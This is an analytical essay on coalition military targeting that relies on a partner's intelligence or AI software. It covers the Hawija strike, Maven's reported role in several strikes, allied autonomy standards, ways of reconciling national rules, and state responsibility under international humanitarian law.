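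The pilot was another supposed safeguard and, according to an earlier minister, could have called off the attack. Dutch News' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) reports that the commission also rejected this claim. The pilots dropped their bombs at night from 8 to 16 kilometres away and could make out the warehouses but no details on the ground, so they had to trust the planning.

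On paper, the strike had five checks after the estimate: an American commander, an expert assessment, a Dutch officer, a lawyer and a pilot. In practice, the Dutch officer was the only Dutch check that could have stopped the strike, and he had not examined the most important danger. The Dutch trusted the Americans, who had left that danger to the commander's judgement.

The Netherlands has since changed its procedures. Instructions from 2020 tell the red card holder more explicitly to ask for information about a target. Just Security reports that the defence minister apologised in 2025 and promised further improvements. A later inquiry by defence ministry staff recommended that planners consider the remaining risks of relying on partners for intelligence and assess the time between the last intelligence update and the strike.

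### Minab and the campaign against Iran

The deadliest known mistake of the US-Israeli campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. One of the main questions about the strike is how old the intelligence behind it was. Palantir's Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

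A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though people may have had longer to judge each one, because many teams can work at once and planners may have prepared targets long before the war. But preparing targets early creates another risk, because a building's use can change after an analyst describes it and before a bomb hits it. A force that strikes a thousand prepared targets at once has to check, at about the same time, that a thousand descriptions are still true.

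Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that month that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

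These explanations can all be true at once. If a database still listed a school as a military building, software could copy the entry correctly into a target list, and an officer who saw it among hundreds of others might approve it without asking for a recent picture. Palantir would then be right that its software had not malfunctioned, but the speed of the process would still have made the old error harder to catch. But a slow process with paper files can also lead to a strike on a building whose use has changed. Without the Pentagon's findings, it is impossible to say which scenario is closest to what happened in Minab.

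There is no public evidence that information from an ally played any part in the strike. Israel and the United States fought the campaign together, but that does not make Minab an example of one state relying on another's AI.

### Maven in Syria, Iraq and Somalia

Reports on earlier US strikes describe the software's role in a little more detail. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the British monitoring group Airwars, describes an attack in Barisha, Syria, in 2019. US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and most of their surveillance was trained on it. About 300 metres away, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men. A third, a farm worker named Barakat, lost his right arm. He said they were on their way home from work.

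The account of Maven's role comes from a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If the account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that people had overlooked, and the mistake was to treat it as a threat. A better detector would not have prevented that mistake, and Maven's detection gave the commander something to attack.

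The US military has linked Maven to specific strikes in Iraq in early 2024. Schuyler Moore, its technology chief for the region, said computer vision had helped identify the targets. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The casualty does not establish that the software made an error, since a strike on a correctly identified target can also kill a bystander.

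Shabibi focuses mainly on Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven at Baledogle air base in December 2017. Its models had been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi concludes that civilian harm increased after AI was introduced and finds no evidence that AI reduced it. The US keeps secret how many strikes the software aided, so Shabibi has to compare harm before and after its introduction and cannot separate strikes that used Maven from those that did not.

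It is hard to isolate the effect of AI because much else changed at about the same time. President Trump relaxed the rules for US strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. The number of strikes also rose. The US command for Africa declared 33 airstrikes in Somalia from 2012 to the end of the Obama administration, including 19 in 2016, according to The War Horse. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 302 declared US actions since 2007, so most of them must have come after Obama left office.

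Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 strikes killed 4 civilians before Maven was introduced and 60 strikes killed 12 afterwards. Deaths tripled, but the rate stayed at one for every five strikes. If Maven found many of the extra targets, it could have contributed to the higher total without making any single strike more dangerous. The higher total therefore wouldn't prove that the software made strikes less accurate, nor would the unchanged rate prove that it did no harm. Looser rules could also have produced the same figures without any AI.

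Counts of the dead are also uncertain. Based on local reports, Airwars estimates that the strikes and other US actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians. The Intercept (2024) reported that the US command had acknowledged five deaths from 288 declared strikes, so Airwars' estimates are 18 to 33 times the official figure. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of Airwars' information on strikes before 2019. If researchers found a larger share of the deaths in later years, harm would appear to rise even if it had stayed the same.

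Shabibi's more cautious conclusion is easier to defend. Supporters of AI targeting often say it will protect civilians, and the experience in Somalia offers no visible support for that claim. But it does not disprove the claim either, because harm might have risen even more without the software. To test the claim, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven and compare them with similar strikes from the same months that did not. They would also have to consider whether commanders used Maven mainly for the harder cases.

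### What the cases have in common

In both coalition cases, the people who acted had a conclusion but little of the evidence behind it. The Patriot crew had a symbol on a radar screen, and the Dutch officer had a target folder and an estimate of zero civilian casualties. US investigators found that the Patriot crew had followed procedure, and the US summary on Hawija judged the strike lawful. A state that checks only whether its officers obeyed the rules could therefore miss the most important causes of such accidents.

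People also relied on safeguards that had failed or never existed. The Tornado's crew did not know that their transponder had failed, and Dutch ministers believed there was an expert assessment when nobody had made one.

These cases don't show how often AI makes such mistakes, or whether it makes more of them than people do, because inquiries are held after disasters and leave out the times when an ally's intelligence was right or software detected a child that an analyst had missed. It is also unclear whether officers would treat a foreign model as the Dutch treated American intelligence. They might be more suspicious of it, as the Israeli soldiers in Shereshevsky's experiments were of AI.

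An inquiry into a coalition strike that used AI could also be harder to conduct. The Dutch commission reported almost ten years after Hawija and relied heavily on witnesses who could still remember a conversation about a mosque. Investigators could not question a model as they would a witness. To learn why it had labelled a building as a factory, they would need the exact version that was running that night, the images it had analysed and a record of what the officer saw. If the partner had since retrained the model without keeping a copy of that version, they might never find out.

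## Whose rules apply when allies strike together

Dutch officers could change the time of the Hawija attack because the aircraft were Dutch and flew under Dutch rules. In a connected system, a strike can combine one ally's drone, another's software and a third's missile within seconds. Each state may have its own rules about what a person must do before the strike.

### What the published standards require

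The main American standard is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each target, but senior officials must approve most kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this requirement in urgent cases.

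Officials sometimes make the directive sound stricter than it is. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that this phrase never appeared in the 2012 version. The 2023 version sets out how to get autonomous weapons approved and does not ban them. An ally that relied on the official's statement would expect a human check that the directive does not guarantee.

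The text may soon change. The White House's 90-day deadline for an update passed on 3 September 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires a review every year, so allies will have to keep checking which version is in force. Congress may add requirements too. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee wants to put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and spell out what that involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

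Britain's policy is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It calls for "meaningful human control", exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry has no list of acceptable systems because it thinks compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does. It also describes the policy as in many ways an "ideal end state", and expects teams that cannot yet meet every requirement to understand the risk and plan how to comply. A British officer may therefore be using a system that does not fully meet the policy.

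NATO's principles of responsible use, which date from 2021 and were revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, as The Cove quotes them. The quoted phrase also appears in the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles. In January 2026 NATO's science organisation published a report on "meaningful human control", according to GovConExec, a news site for government contractors. The independent researcher Oktenli (2026) writes in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* that the United States rejects that term.

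Oktenli cites the 2021 coalition agreement for Germany's position. In it, the governing parties rejected lethal autonomous weapons that operate entirely without human control and promised to seek an international ban. That coalition has since left office, and an agreement between political parties does not bind soldiers.

Australia's policy of March 2026 requires lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles, and proportionate controls. The lawfulness requirement includes the legal review of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. But the policy does not define what a commander must do before acting on an AI recommendation. According to The Cove, in practice Australian commanders deployed with allies follow whichever standard the partner has built into the targeting tool.

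| Standard | Key words | Must a person approve each target? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Directive 3000.09 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Not if the Pentagon has approved the weapon for autonomous use |
| Britain, JSP 936 | "meaningful human control" | Depends on the context |
| NATO, principles of responsible use | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Not specified |
| Germany, 2021 coalition agreement | Rejects weapons entirely without human control | Not specified |
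| Australia, March 2026 policy | Lawfulness, values-based principles, proportionate controls | Not specified |

### Which differences matter to an operator

Some differences are only in the wording. The 2023 American directive dropped the word "human" before "operator", but it defines an operator as a person, according to a comparison of the old and new versions by Human Rights Watch (2023).

"Judgment" and "control" may also differ less than they seem. A commander could exercise judgment by choosing the area and hour before launching a weapon, whereas control suggests being able to step in later. But the American directive also requires clear procedures for switching off a system's functions, and British policy lets the degree of human involvement vary, so the same weapon could satisfy both policies. The Cove calls the American, British and NATO formulas "siblings".

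The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does affect what an operator may do. The operator may select a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, and leave the weapon to attack it, but a model of tank does not count as a specific group. An American officer could therefore send such a weapon against three launchers on a certain road. Ordering it to hit any launcher it finds in the valley would make it an autonomous weapon, and the U.S. Department of Defense forbids commanders to use a weapon that way without specific approval, with a few mostly defensive exceptions. An ally that does not make this distinction might let its officers give either order.

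The standards also cover different systems. British policy applies to every defence project that includes AI, so it would cover A's launcher detector. The American directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it probably would not cover software that only analyses video from an unarmed drone. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which could bring such software under the directive.

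Oktenli contrasts Germany's position with American policy. Even a ban may cover less than it seems to, because there is no internationally agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). For example, if a commander approves an area and a weapon then finds its own targets there, some people would say the weapon is not operating "entirely" without human control.

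None of these standards is enough to authorise a strike. An officer also needs permission under rules of engagement and national caveats. These are often secret, so allies with similar published standards may still give their officers very different orders.

### Three allies, one launcher

Oktenli imagines three allies on one network. In terms of the truck example, A lets a weapon attack by itself inside an area a commander has approved in advance. B requires a person to authorise each strike. C requires no specific authorisation for what it considers self-defence. We assume that A and C require a person's approval in all other cases. A's drone finds a launcher, B has the nearest weapon, and the coalition commander has set the network to follow C's rules.

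Oktenli sees three candidates for the governing rule: that of the state that fires, that of the state whose sensors and data supplied the target, and the one the commander has set for the network. They give different answers in two situations:

| Governing rule | Launcher parked inside the approved area, threatening nobody | Launcher outside the area, about to fire on coalition troops |
|---|---|---|
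| State that fires (B) | Wait for a person | Wait for a person |
| State that supplied the target (A) | Strike automatically | Wait for a person |
| Coalition commander (C's rules) | Wait for a person | Strike automatically |

If A fires at a launcher that B has found, the first two rows change places. Under the firing state's rule, A's weapon could strike the parked launcher automatically, using information from B, which would never allow its own weapons to do so.

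The firing state's rule is closest to current practice, since the red card already lets a nation keep its own forces out of a strike. It is probably the best starting point, but it gives the state that supplied the target no say in how others use its information. Applying the supplier's rule instead would give it that say, but it would create a worse problem, because B's weapon could attack the parked launcher before any officer in B had seen it. Under the commander's rule, the whole force would follow the same rule, but states have national caveats because they do not want to leave such decisions to a coalition commander.

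Oktenli's stronger argument is that nobody designates in advance which state's rules govern a joint strike. A cautious ally might learn only afterwards that it had taken part in a strike its own rules forbade. Oktenli also argues that the chain of command cannot settle which rules apply, because autonomous systems act faster than a commander can decide. That is true of individual strikes, but a commander could still announce the governing rules the day before. Oktenli accepts that the problem is not yet a crisis.

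C's rule is not unusual where people have only seconds to react. Sari (2026), a professor of international law, writes that more than twenty states besides the United States have adopted Phalanx, an American defensive system. So far, armed forces have used such systems mainly against missiles and military aircraft, where few civilians are present. The American directive exempts some of these systems from senior review if an operator supervises them and they defend bases or crewed vehicles by attacking equipment, not people. The case for automatic fire is much weaker when the target is a truck in a village. Defensive fire can also go wrong in the air, as it did when the Patriot crew fired in self-defence at a British Tornado.

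### Applying the strictest rule

In *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence*, Oktenli proposes that each participating state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before allies field a shared autonomous system. The system would apply the most restrictive threshold by default and record which one it had used. The allies would also rehearse disagreements in exercises. Oktenli points out that allied staffs already negotiate such matters informally under time pressure.

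When rules cover several things at once, no single state may have the strictest rule on all of them. The system can then allow only the strikes that every state permits, which mathematicians call the intersection of the sets:

strikes the system allows = strikes A permits ∩ strikes B permits ∩ strikes C permits

Each strike in these sets includes its conditions, such as the place and whether a person has approved it. With some invented limits, the result could look like this:

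| Condition | A | B | C | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by a person | Not needed inside the approved area | Always needed | Not needed in self-defence | Always needed |
| Minimum confidence score | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Minimum distance from a hospital | 200 m | 500 m | 300 m | 500 m |

Suppose A's software finds a parked launcher two kilometres from the nearest hospital and gives it a score of 0.96. All three states would permit a strike if a person approved it, so it no longer matters whose rule governs. The system therefore requests approval from B's officer and waits. It would not request approval to strike the original truck, which scored 0.91, because C requires at least 0.95.

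Suppose rockets will hit C's troops in 15 seconds. C has a gun that could shoot them down, but the combined rule requires a person's approval, which takes 40 seconds. No action that all three states permit can be taken in time, so the system does nothing, although C's gun would have fired if C had been on its own.

One way to avoid this is to count only the states whose weapons or information contribute to a particular engagement. If C's gun uses C's own radar, B's rule would not apply. If the gun depends on B's radar, B would have to declare an exception for incoming rockets, which it might well do if it has similar guns at its own bases.

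Applying only the rules of the states that contribute to a strike also limits each state's veto. If the strictest rule applied to everyone on the network, B could stop A from using its own weapon against a target that A had found with its own drone.

If a strike must satisfy every participating state's rules, adding a state can never make more strikes permissible. If each state permitted 95% of proposed strikes and their objections were unrelated, three states would all permit 86%, but 32 states would all permit only 19%. In practice the figure for 32 would be higher, because many states would object to the same strikes, but a system that works for three close allies could still be nearly useless for all 32 NATO members.

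### Delay, secrecy and judgement

Software can compare the rules almost instantly, but waiting for a person whenever one ally requires it removes much of the speed the autonomous system was supposed to provide. That delay seems reasonable when the target is a parked truck. But holding fire can also lead to deaths, and under the American directive, the aim is explicitly not the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

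The intersection includes only what states permit and leaves out what they oblige their forces to do. Suppose A orders its forces to protect allied troops under attack, but B forbids the only strike that would protect them. Applying the strictest rule would stop the strike and leave A's forces in breach of their orders. Software cannot resolve this, so the governments would have to settle such conflicts beforehand. Oktenli's proposed exercises could at least reveal them before a war.

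States may also refuse to declare their rules. If an enemy learned that B never strikes within 500 metres of a hospital, it could place its launchers 400 metres away. B could keep the number on its own server and answer only yes or no, but an ally that could send test questions would need only ten well-chosen ones to find a limit between 0 and 1,000 metres to within about a metre. A log that recorded which state's threshold had stopped a strike would also reveal something about that state's rules. B could reduce the risk by declaring only rules that are already public, such as a requirement for human approval, and leaving its representative to apply the rest, but the automatic check would then be incomplete.

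Many rules also depend on judgement. A computer can measure the distance to a hospital, but it cannot settle whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage. Phrases such as "appropriate levels" and "context-appropriate" are hard to turn into code, and Britain has deliberately avoided listing what is acceptable. A more workable system would answer only the simplest questions itself, with "permit" or "forbid", and refer the rest to a named person.

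To make Australia's standard more specific, The Cove proposes that Defence publish a matrix of five targeting phases, three tempos and three roles for AI, with a procedure for each of the 45 combinations. These range from AI that helps staff develop a target over several days to AI that recommends an urgent strike and carries it out. If allies filled in the same matrix, they could see where they disagreed without reducing their whole policy to one number. Writing the procedures would be a lot of work, though, and The Cove does not suggest what they should be.

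Officers can apply some of this without new software. The Cove suggests that an Australian legal officer ask whether Australian rules of engagement authorise a strike, whatever partner standard the tool reflects. If they do not, the officer should refuse, even if the partner would go ahead.

Even if the system contained every state's rules, it could still approve a strike on a farmer, because the strictest rule determines what allies may do only if the information is right. If A's model mistakes the farmer's truck for a launcher, the software applies all three states' rules for launchers, and the strike may pass. The combined minimum score of 0.95 offers little protection unless the score is well calibrated for the area.

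### Caveats that software enforces

Allies already use a simpler version of this idea to control information. Coalitions have tracked national caveats in "enormous spreadsheets", according to CSET. An officer who wants to use an image has to find the right entry, understand the restriction and remember it while working in another program. If the state that supplied the image changes the restriction, everyone needs the updated spreadsheet.

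If a nation marks a commercial image "not for targeting", NATO's Maven system can attach that restriction to the file as a metadata tag, which keeps the image out of targeting workflows. Lieutenant Colonel Lubecke of NATO's Maven team told AFCEA that users can no longer target with such an image by mistake.

Lubecke argues that Maven strengthens national control of data because it can restrict each item separately, with cryptography binding the restriction to the data. A nation that shared an image used to rely on people not to forward it by email. Some databases also check access only at entry, so anyone who gets in can see all the contents.

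This argument works well for files. A state might also share more if it knew that a careless officer could not use its images to plan a strike. The tag is much easier to enforce than Oktenli's thresholds, because the software does not have to assess the strike. But if NATO staff misread a caveat when they build it into the software, the system will apply the mistake to every image the caveat covers, whereas the next officer to use a spreadsheet might notice it.

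The tag restricts use of the image but may not restrict use of the conclusions people draw from it. Suppose an analyst in B opens the image for general planning, which its owner allows, and notices a launcher beside a mill. The analyst mentions the launcher in a daily report, and targeting staff who read the report send a drone to the mill. The drone's video has no tag because B filmed it. B can now plan a strike from the video without putting the restricted image into a targeting workflow, even though it would not have looked there without the image.

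If software kept a full record of provenance, it could pass the tag on to everything that people or models produce from the image, but this would soon restrict too much. If 2% of images and reports had the tag and each daily report drew on 40 of them at random, about 55% of daily reports would inherit it. Staff would probably start asking for exceptions, and someone would have to decide whether a sentence about a mill depended on one image. No record could show how far the analyst's memory of the image had influenced a later decision.

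Keeping an image out of targeting can also remove evidence against a strike. If the restricted image showed children climbing onto the truck, the officer deciding whether to attack it would not see them. A state that restricts an image to avoid contributing to a strike may therefore want an exception that lets staff use the image to stop one.

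## What the law requires of a state that relies on a partner's AI

Suppose B's pilot bombs the truck because of the label A supplied, and the truck turns out to have been carrying pipes. International law gives the two states different duties, and one can be responsible when the other is not.

### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. Every NATO member except the United States and Turkey has ratified the Protocol, according to Davit Khachatryan's *Diverging Standards in the Legal Review of LAWS* (Lieber Institute, West Point, 2025). Lawyers widely regard the duty to verify as customary law, which also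 binds states outside the treaty.

What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the military situation, so an officer who has two days must check more than an officer who has ten minutes. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) accepts this but argues that armed forces cannot choose a fast AI system and then use the time pressure it creates to excuse missing checks. The enemy has set the deadline if the truck is about to drive off, but B has set it if its officer has only ninety seconds because B lets 160 recommendations an hour reach four reviewers. This is more an argument than a settled rule, but it is sensible, because otherwise a state could reduce its legal duties by buying faster software.

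### Acting on an unexplained label

No rule forbids an officer from relying on an ally's information. Commanders have always acted on reports from scouts and informants whose reasoning they could not inspect, and Article 57 does not require officers to see all the evidence for themselves. The legal question is what else B's officer could have done before the strike.

If B has a drone four minutes away and the truck will stay for ten, it is feasible to check the truck with the drone, and A's label alone will probably not satisfy the duty. The same is true if B can quickly call A's analyst. If A refuses to send the video, B's officer is not at fault for failing to watch it, but must still decide whether the remaining evidence is good enough.

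The law's requirements are less clear when no further check is possible. B could claim that its officer had done everything feasible because no further check was, but that reading would make the duty weakest for the officer who knew least. The Protocol partly prevents this by requiring attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so an officer who has only a label needs a good reason to trust it.

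The score of 0.91 is not such a reason by itself. The real chance that the truck is a launcher could be well below half if launchers are much rarer near the village than in the images A used for calibration. An officer who knew this could hardly claim to have verified the target. B would be in a much better position if tests had shown that such labels were right nine times in ten in similar villages, even if nobody could explain how the model produced them.

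A's assurances cannot replace that evidence. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) stresses that commanders remain responsible for verifying targets whatever technology they use.

### When a mistake is not a violation

A state can kill a civilian by mistake without necessarily breaking the law. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, imagines villagers fleeing from fighters towards a military base after dark, carrying machetes for protection. The base's automated defence system flags them as a possible threat, and they do not respond to warnings. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to look, they wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, and the commander authorises fire. In the other, the system fires without separate confirmation.

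Pacholska argues that the first version involves no violation, provided the commander did everything feasible. It makes no legal difference whether the wrong information came from the sentries or from an advanced AI system. In the second version the state broke the law, because its commander deployed a system that attacked without the checks that were possible.

Lawyers disagree about whether a state violates the rule against attacking civilians when its forces make a reasonable mistake. Some hold that it does, because the rule is objective. Pacholska cites a 2005 award by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission and a 2017 judgment of the British High Court that both treated intent as part of the rule, but accepts that this support is modest. The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to, because investigators often find that somebody skipped a feasible check. After the 2015 US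 air strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, US military investigators treated such a failure as a violation of both the duty to take precautions and the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

Pacholska's commander also had a separate check by people at the base, which B's officer lacks. If B relies only on A's label, it will find it harder to show that the mistake was reasonable.

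### Weapons reviews

A state needs to start testing a model well before a strike. Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

According to Khachatryan, only a minority of the Protocol's parties review all new weapons and methods, and fewer than half of NATO's members conduct formal reviews. These counts are rough because states publish little about the process. The United States is not bound by Article 36 but has reviewed new weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, and it cancelled an Army anti-personnel laser in the 1990s after one such review. An ally that is bound by Article 36 may therefore still lack the working review procedure that the United States has.

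It is also unclear whether the duty covers A's detector, which cannot hurt anyone by itself. Klonowska (2022) argues that Article 36 can apply to AI decision-support systems as means or methods of warfare, even though they are not weapons. Boutin agrees in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, and points out that data from a system meant only for surveillance may later be used in targeting.

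Damian Copeland, another specialist in weapons law, proposes that states ask what a system does instead of arguing about what to call it. If international law regulates one of the system's functions, they should check whether the system can perform that function lawfully. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja support this approach in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). A's detector helps distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones, a function the law plainly regulates, so it would need a review.

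Copeland's method is easier to use, but it mostly describes what states can choose to do. A government that wanted to avoid a review could still say that the treaty does not require one, and Klonowska's argument answers that claim better.

Even a proper review may miss the main danger. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel, AI systems that Israel has used in Gaza, could in principle meet the formal criteria of Article 36. They are more concerned about how forces use such systems, particularly how many targets the systems generate and how quickly. A review of A's detector would therefore have limited use unless it also covered how many labels each officer has to assess.

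### Systems that a state uses but never acquired

A state clearly has to review the weapons it imports. Khachatryan writes that an American drone becomes "new" again when France, Poland or Norway orders it, and that the buyer has to reach its own legal judgement. But state B only receives labels from software that state A owns and runs, so B might argue that it has nothing to review.

The best argument against this relies on the words "adopts" and "method". If B orders its officers to strike on the basis of A's labels, it has adopted a new way of choosing targets, wherever the software runs. B could object that allies have always shared intelligence and that lawyers cannot review every new source. A reasonable limit would be to review only standing arrangements in which a partner's AI nominates targets, not occasional reports. B's lawyers could do this without having the model, but they would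 need to know what it detects, how often it is wrong in relevant conditions and which checks B's officers must make.

Shared platforms create a similar difficulty. NATO owns its version of Maven but is not a party to the Protocol, so the duty stays with the member states whose officers use the platform. The legal questions may go unanswered if every member assumes that NATO or another ally has dealt with them.

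### Models that change after the review

The International Committee of the Red Cross reads Article 36 as requiring a new review after every significant change. Retraining that makes the detector find more launchers but also flag more farm trucks would probably count, while a new colour scheme for the map would not. B might not learn of the retraining, because A's message omits the model version.

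Reviews can easily fall behind. If A retrains its model every week and B's review takes six weeks, the version B approves will already be several versions out of date. The models in the AUKUS trial changed while the drones were in the air. Goussac and Liivoja compare acquiring some military AI to buying a service, which keeps changing after the contract starts. Reviewers would have to adapt to those changes.

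A system may also need a new review when people change how they use it. Assaad and Dorsey cite Maven, which began as a tool for analysing video and later acquired targeting functions as operators experimented with it. A lawyer who had approved the original tool would not have considered whether it was good enough to select targets.

Secrecy makes it harder for a state to review a partner's AI. Khachatryan describes Fury, an autonomous aircraft that the US company Anduril is developing. The company treats the model and its core software as trade secrets, and US export rules keep critical parts in encrypted modules. An importing state might therefore be unable to examine the algorithm that separates a real threat from a false signal, but Article 36 would still require it to judge whether it could use the aircraft lawfully.

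### Unlawful assistance

State A may be responsible for helping State B even though A did not drop the bomb. The general rule is Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The International Court of Justice recognised Article 16 as customary law in 2007. *Aiding and Assisting* (Moynihan, 2016) breaks the rule down into four conditions.

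State A must first have given aid or assistance, which can include intelligence used to locate a target. That assistance must also be sufficiently linked to the unlawful act. It need not have been essential, but it should have contributed significantly to the act. Moynihan doubts that giving another state's police ten jeeps for traffic duty would meet this condition if the gift merely freed other jeeps for use in abuses elsewhere. State A's label would easily meet it, because State B had no other reason to attack the truck.

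The strike must also be one that would have been unlawful if A had carried it out. This condition is rarely a problem with customary rules on protecting civilians, but it could matter if B had broken a treaty rule that did not bind A. Most of the disagreement is about the remaining condition, which concerns what A knew or intended.

If A meets all four conditions, it is responsible for its own assistance and B remains responsible for the strike. But Article 16 applies only if B has broken the law. If B's officer made a reasonable mistake and Pacholska is right that such a mistake is not a violation, A has not assisted an unlawful act, even if A's label caused the mistake.

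### Knowledge, intent and wilful blindness

The text of Article 16 requires a state to know the circumstances of the unlawful act. The Commission's commentary also requires that the state intended to facilitate the act. Lawyers have argued ever since about which standard applies.

Milanovic (2021), in *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law*, sets out the main arguments over whether complicity requires intent or only knowledge. Those who favour a knowledge test say a state that sold weapons knowing the buyer would commit war crimes should not escape responsibility just because it wanted only the money. Those who favour an intent test fear that a looser test would discourage useful cooperation, for example against terrorism. They also point out that states often help partners with poor records. Most governments have not said which test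 they favour.

Moynihan thinks that Article 16 probably requires intent as well as knowledge. Milanovic considers the choice between intent and knowledge largely a false one, because a state can intend a result that it does not want. On this account, A would be at fault if it meant to help B commit the violation, if it sent the label while practically certain that B would use it to commit one, or if it deliberately avoided information that would have made it certain.

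The last of these, wilful blindness, requires more than carelessness. During the drafting of Article 16, the Netherlands proposed covering states that "should have known" about the unlawful act, but the Commission did not adopt the proposal. Moynihan concludes that the article imposes no general duty to make enquiries. But if a state has credible evidence of violations and makes no enquiries, a court may find that it was wilfully blind.

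An example that did not involve AI shows the difference more clearly. A British parliamentary committee found 232 cases between 2001 and 2010 in which British personnel apparently kept supplying questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew or suspected, or should have suspected, that a detainee was being mistreated. Milanovic accepts that officials may not have understood the risk at first, but finds it impossible to believe that they still did not understand it once a pattern had emerged.

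Knowing a model's error rate is different from knowing that a particular strike will hit the wrong target. Suppose 9% of A's labels are wrong and the errors are independent. If B strikes 50 labelled vehicles without further checks, the chance that it hits at least one wrong vehicle is about 99%. A can be almost certain that an error will occur without knowing which strike it will be. An error alone is not unlawful if B has done everything feasible to avoid it, but A's legal position is much worse if it also knows that B approves the labels without checking them.

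Boutin describes almost this situation, in which one state supplies AI-generated targets for another to verify and the second attacks without adequate human approval. Boutin considers the supplier responsible once it is aware of the wrongful conduct, for instance because of recurrent targeting mistakes. Milanovic would go further for serious violations of the law of armed conflict: a state may arguably be responsible if it knew of a substantial risk of such violations and consciously disregarded it. Under that standard, A might have to act before it was certain of its partner's wrongdoing.

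### Does secrecy excuse ignorance?

If B fires without knowing the model's weaknesses, A's secrecy about them is a poor excuse. B knows that it has not seen the model's error rates, so it has reason to look for other evidence before attacking. Boutin argues that secrecy does not remove a buyer's duty to seek information about a system and test it, and it would be odd if B owed less care merely because it had left the system in A's hands.

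Human Rights Watch distinguishes several kinds of opacity. Even a model's developers may not understand its reasoning. A government may also classify information that it could share, or leave users without documents, training or time. These obstacles need different remedies. B cannot make A explain something that nobody understands, but it can ask for test results and refuse to use the labels if A will not provide any.

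Human Rights Watch argues that people who cannot tell when a system is unreliable cannot comply with the law. That seems too strict as a general rule. An officer can rely on an experienced scout's record without knowing why the scout thinks a vehicle is a launcher. The argument is stronger when a model has no known record or is used in conditions where nobody has tested it.

A may also not know whether B's officer will check the label before attacking. Under Article 16, that ignorance normally protects A unless A has deliberately preserved it. If A stopped recording complaints about misidentified trucks to keep them from its lawyers, the missing records would count against it.

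A also cannot claim ignorance just because the information stayed with junior staff. As Moynihan explains, a state knows what is known by any person or group whose acts are legally attributable to it. A's analyst thought the tubes looked short for a launcher, so A knew of a specific doubt that never reached B. A's lawyers therefore could not say that nobody had questioned the label, although the analyst's comment does not show that A knew the truck was civilian.

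### Four versions of one strike

The results differ according to what investigators find after the strike on the farm truck. In the table, A's label was wrong every time.

| What investigators find | B, which fired | A, which supplied the label |
|---|---|---|
| B's officer made every feasible check and the mistake was reasonable | Probably no violation, though some lawyers disagree | No unlawful assistance if B broke no rule |
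| B had a drone nearby and nobody used it | Violated the duty to verify | Responsible only if it knew, or avoided learning, that B would strike without checking |
| The same, and A knew that B had already struck several farm trucks without checking | Violated the duty to verify | Probably responsible for assisting B |
| B's officer made every feasible check, but A knew that its model often mistook pipes for launch tubes and did not tell B | Probably no violation | Not responsible under Article 16, but possibly for breaking its own duties |

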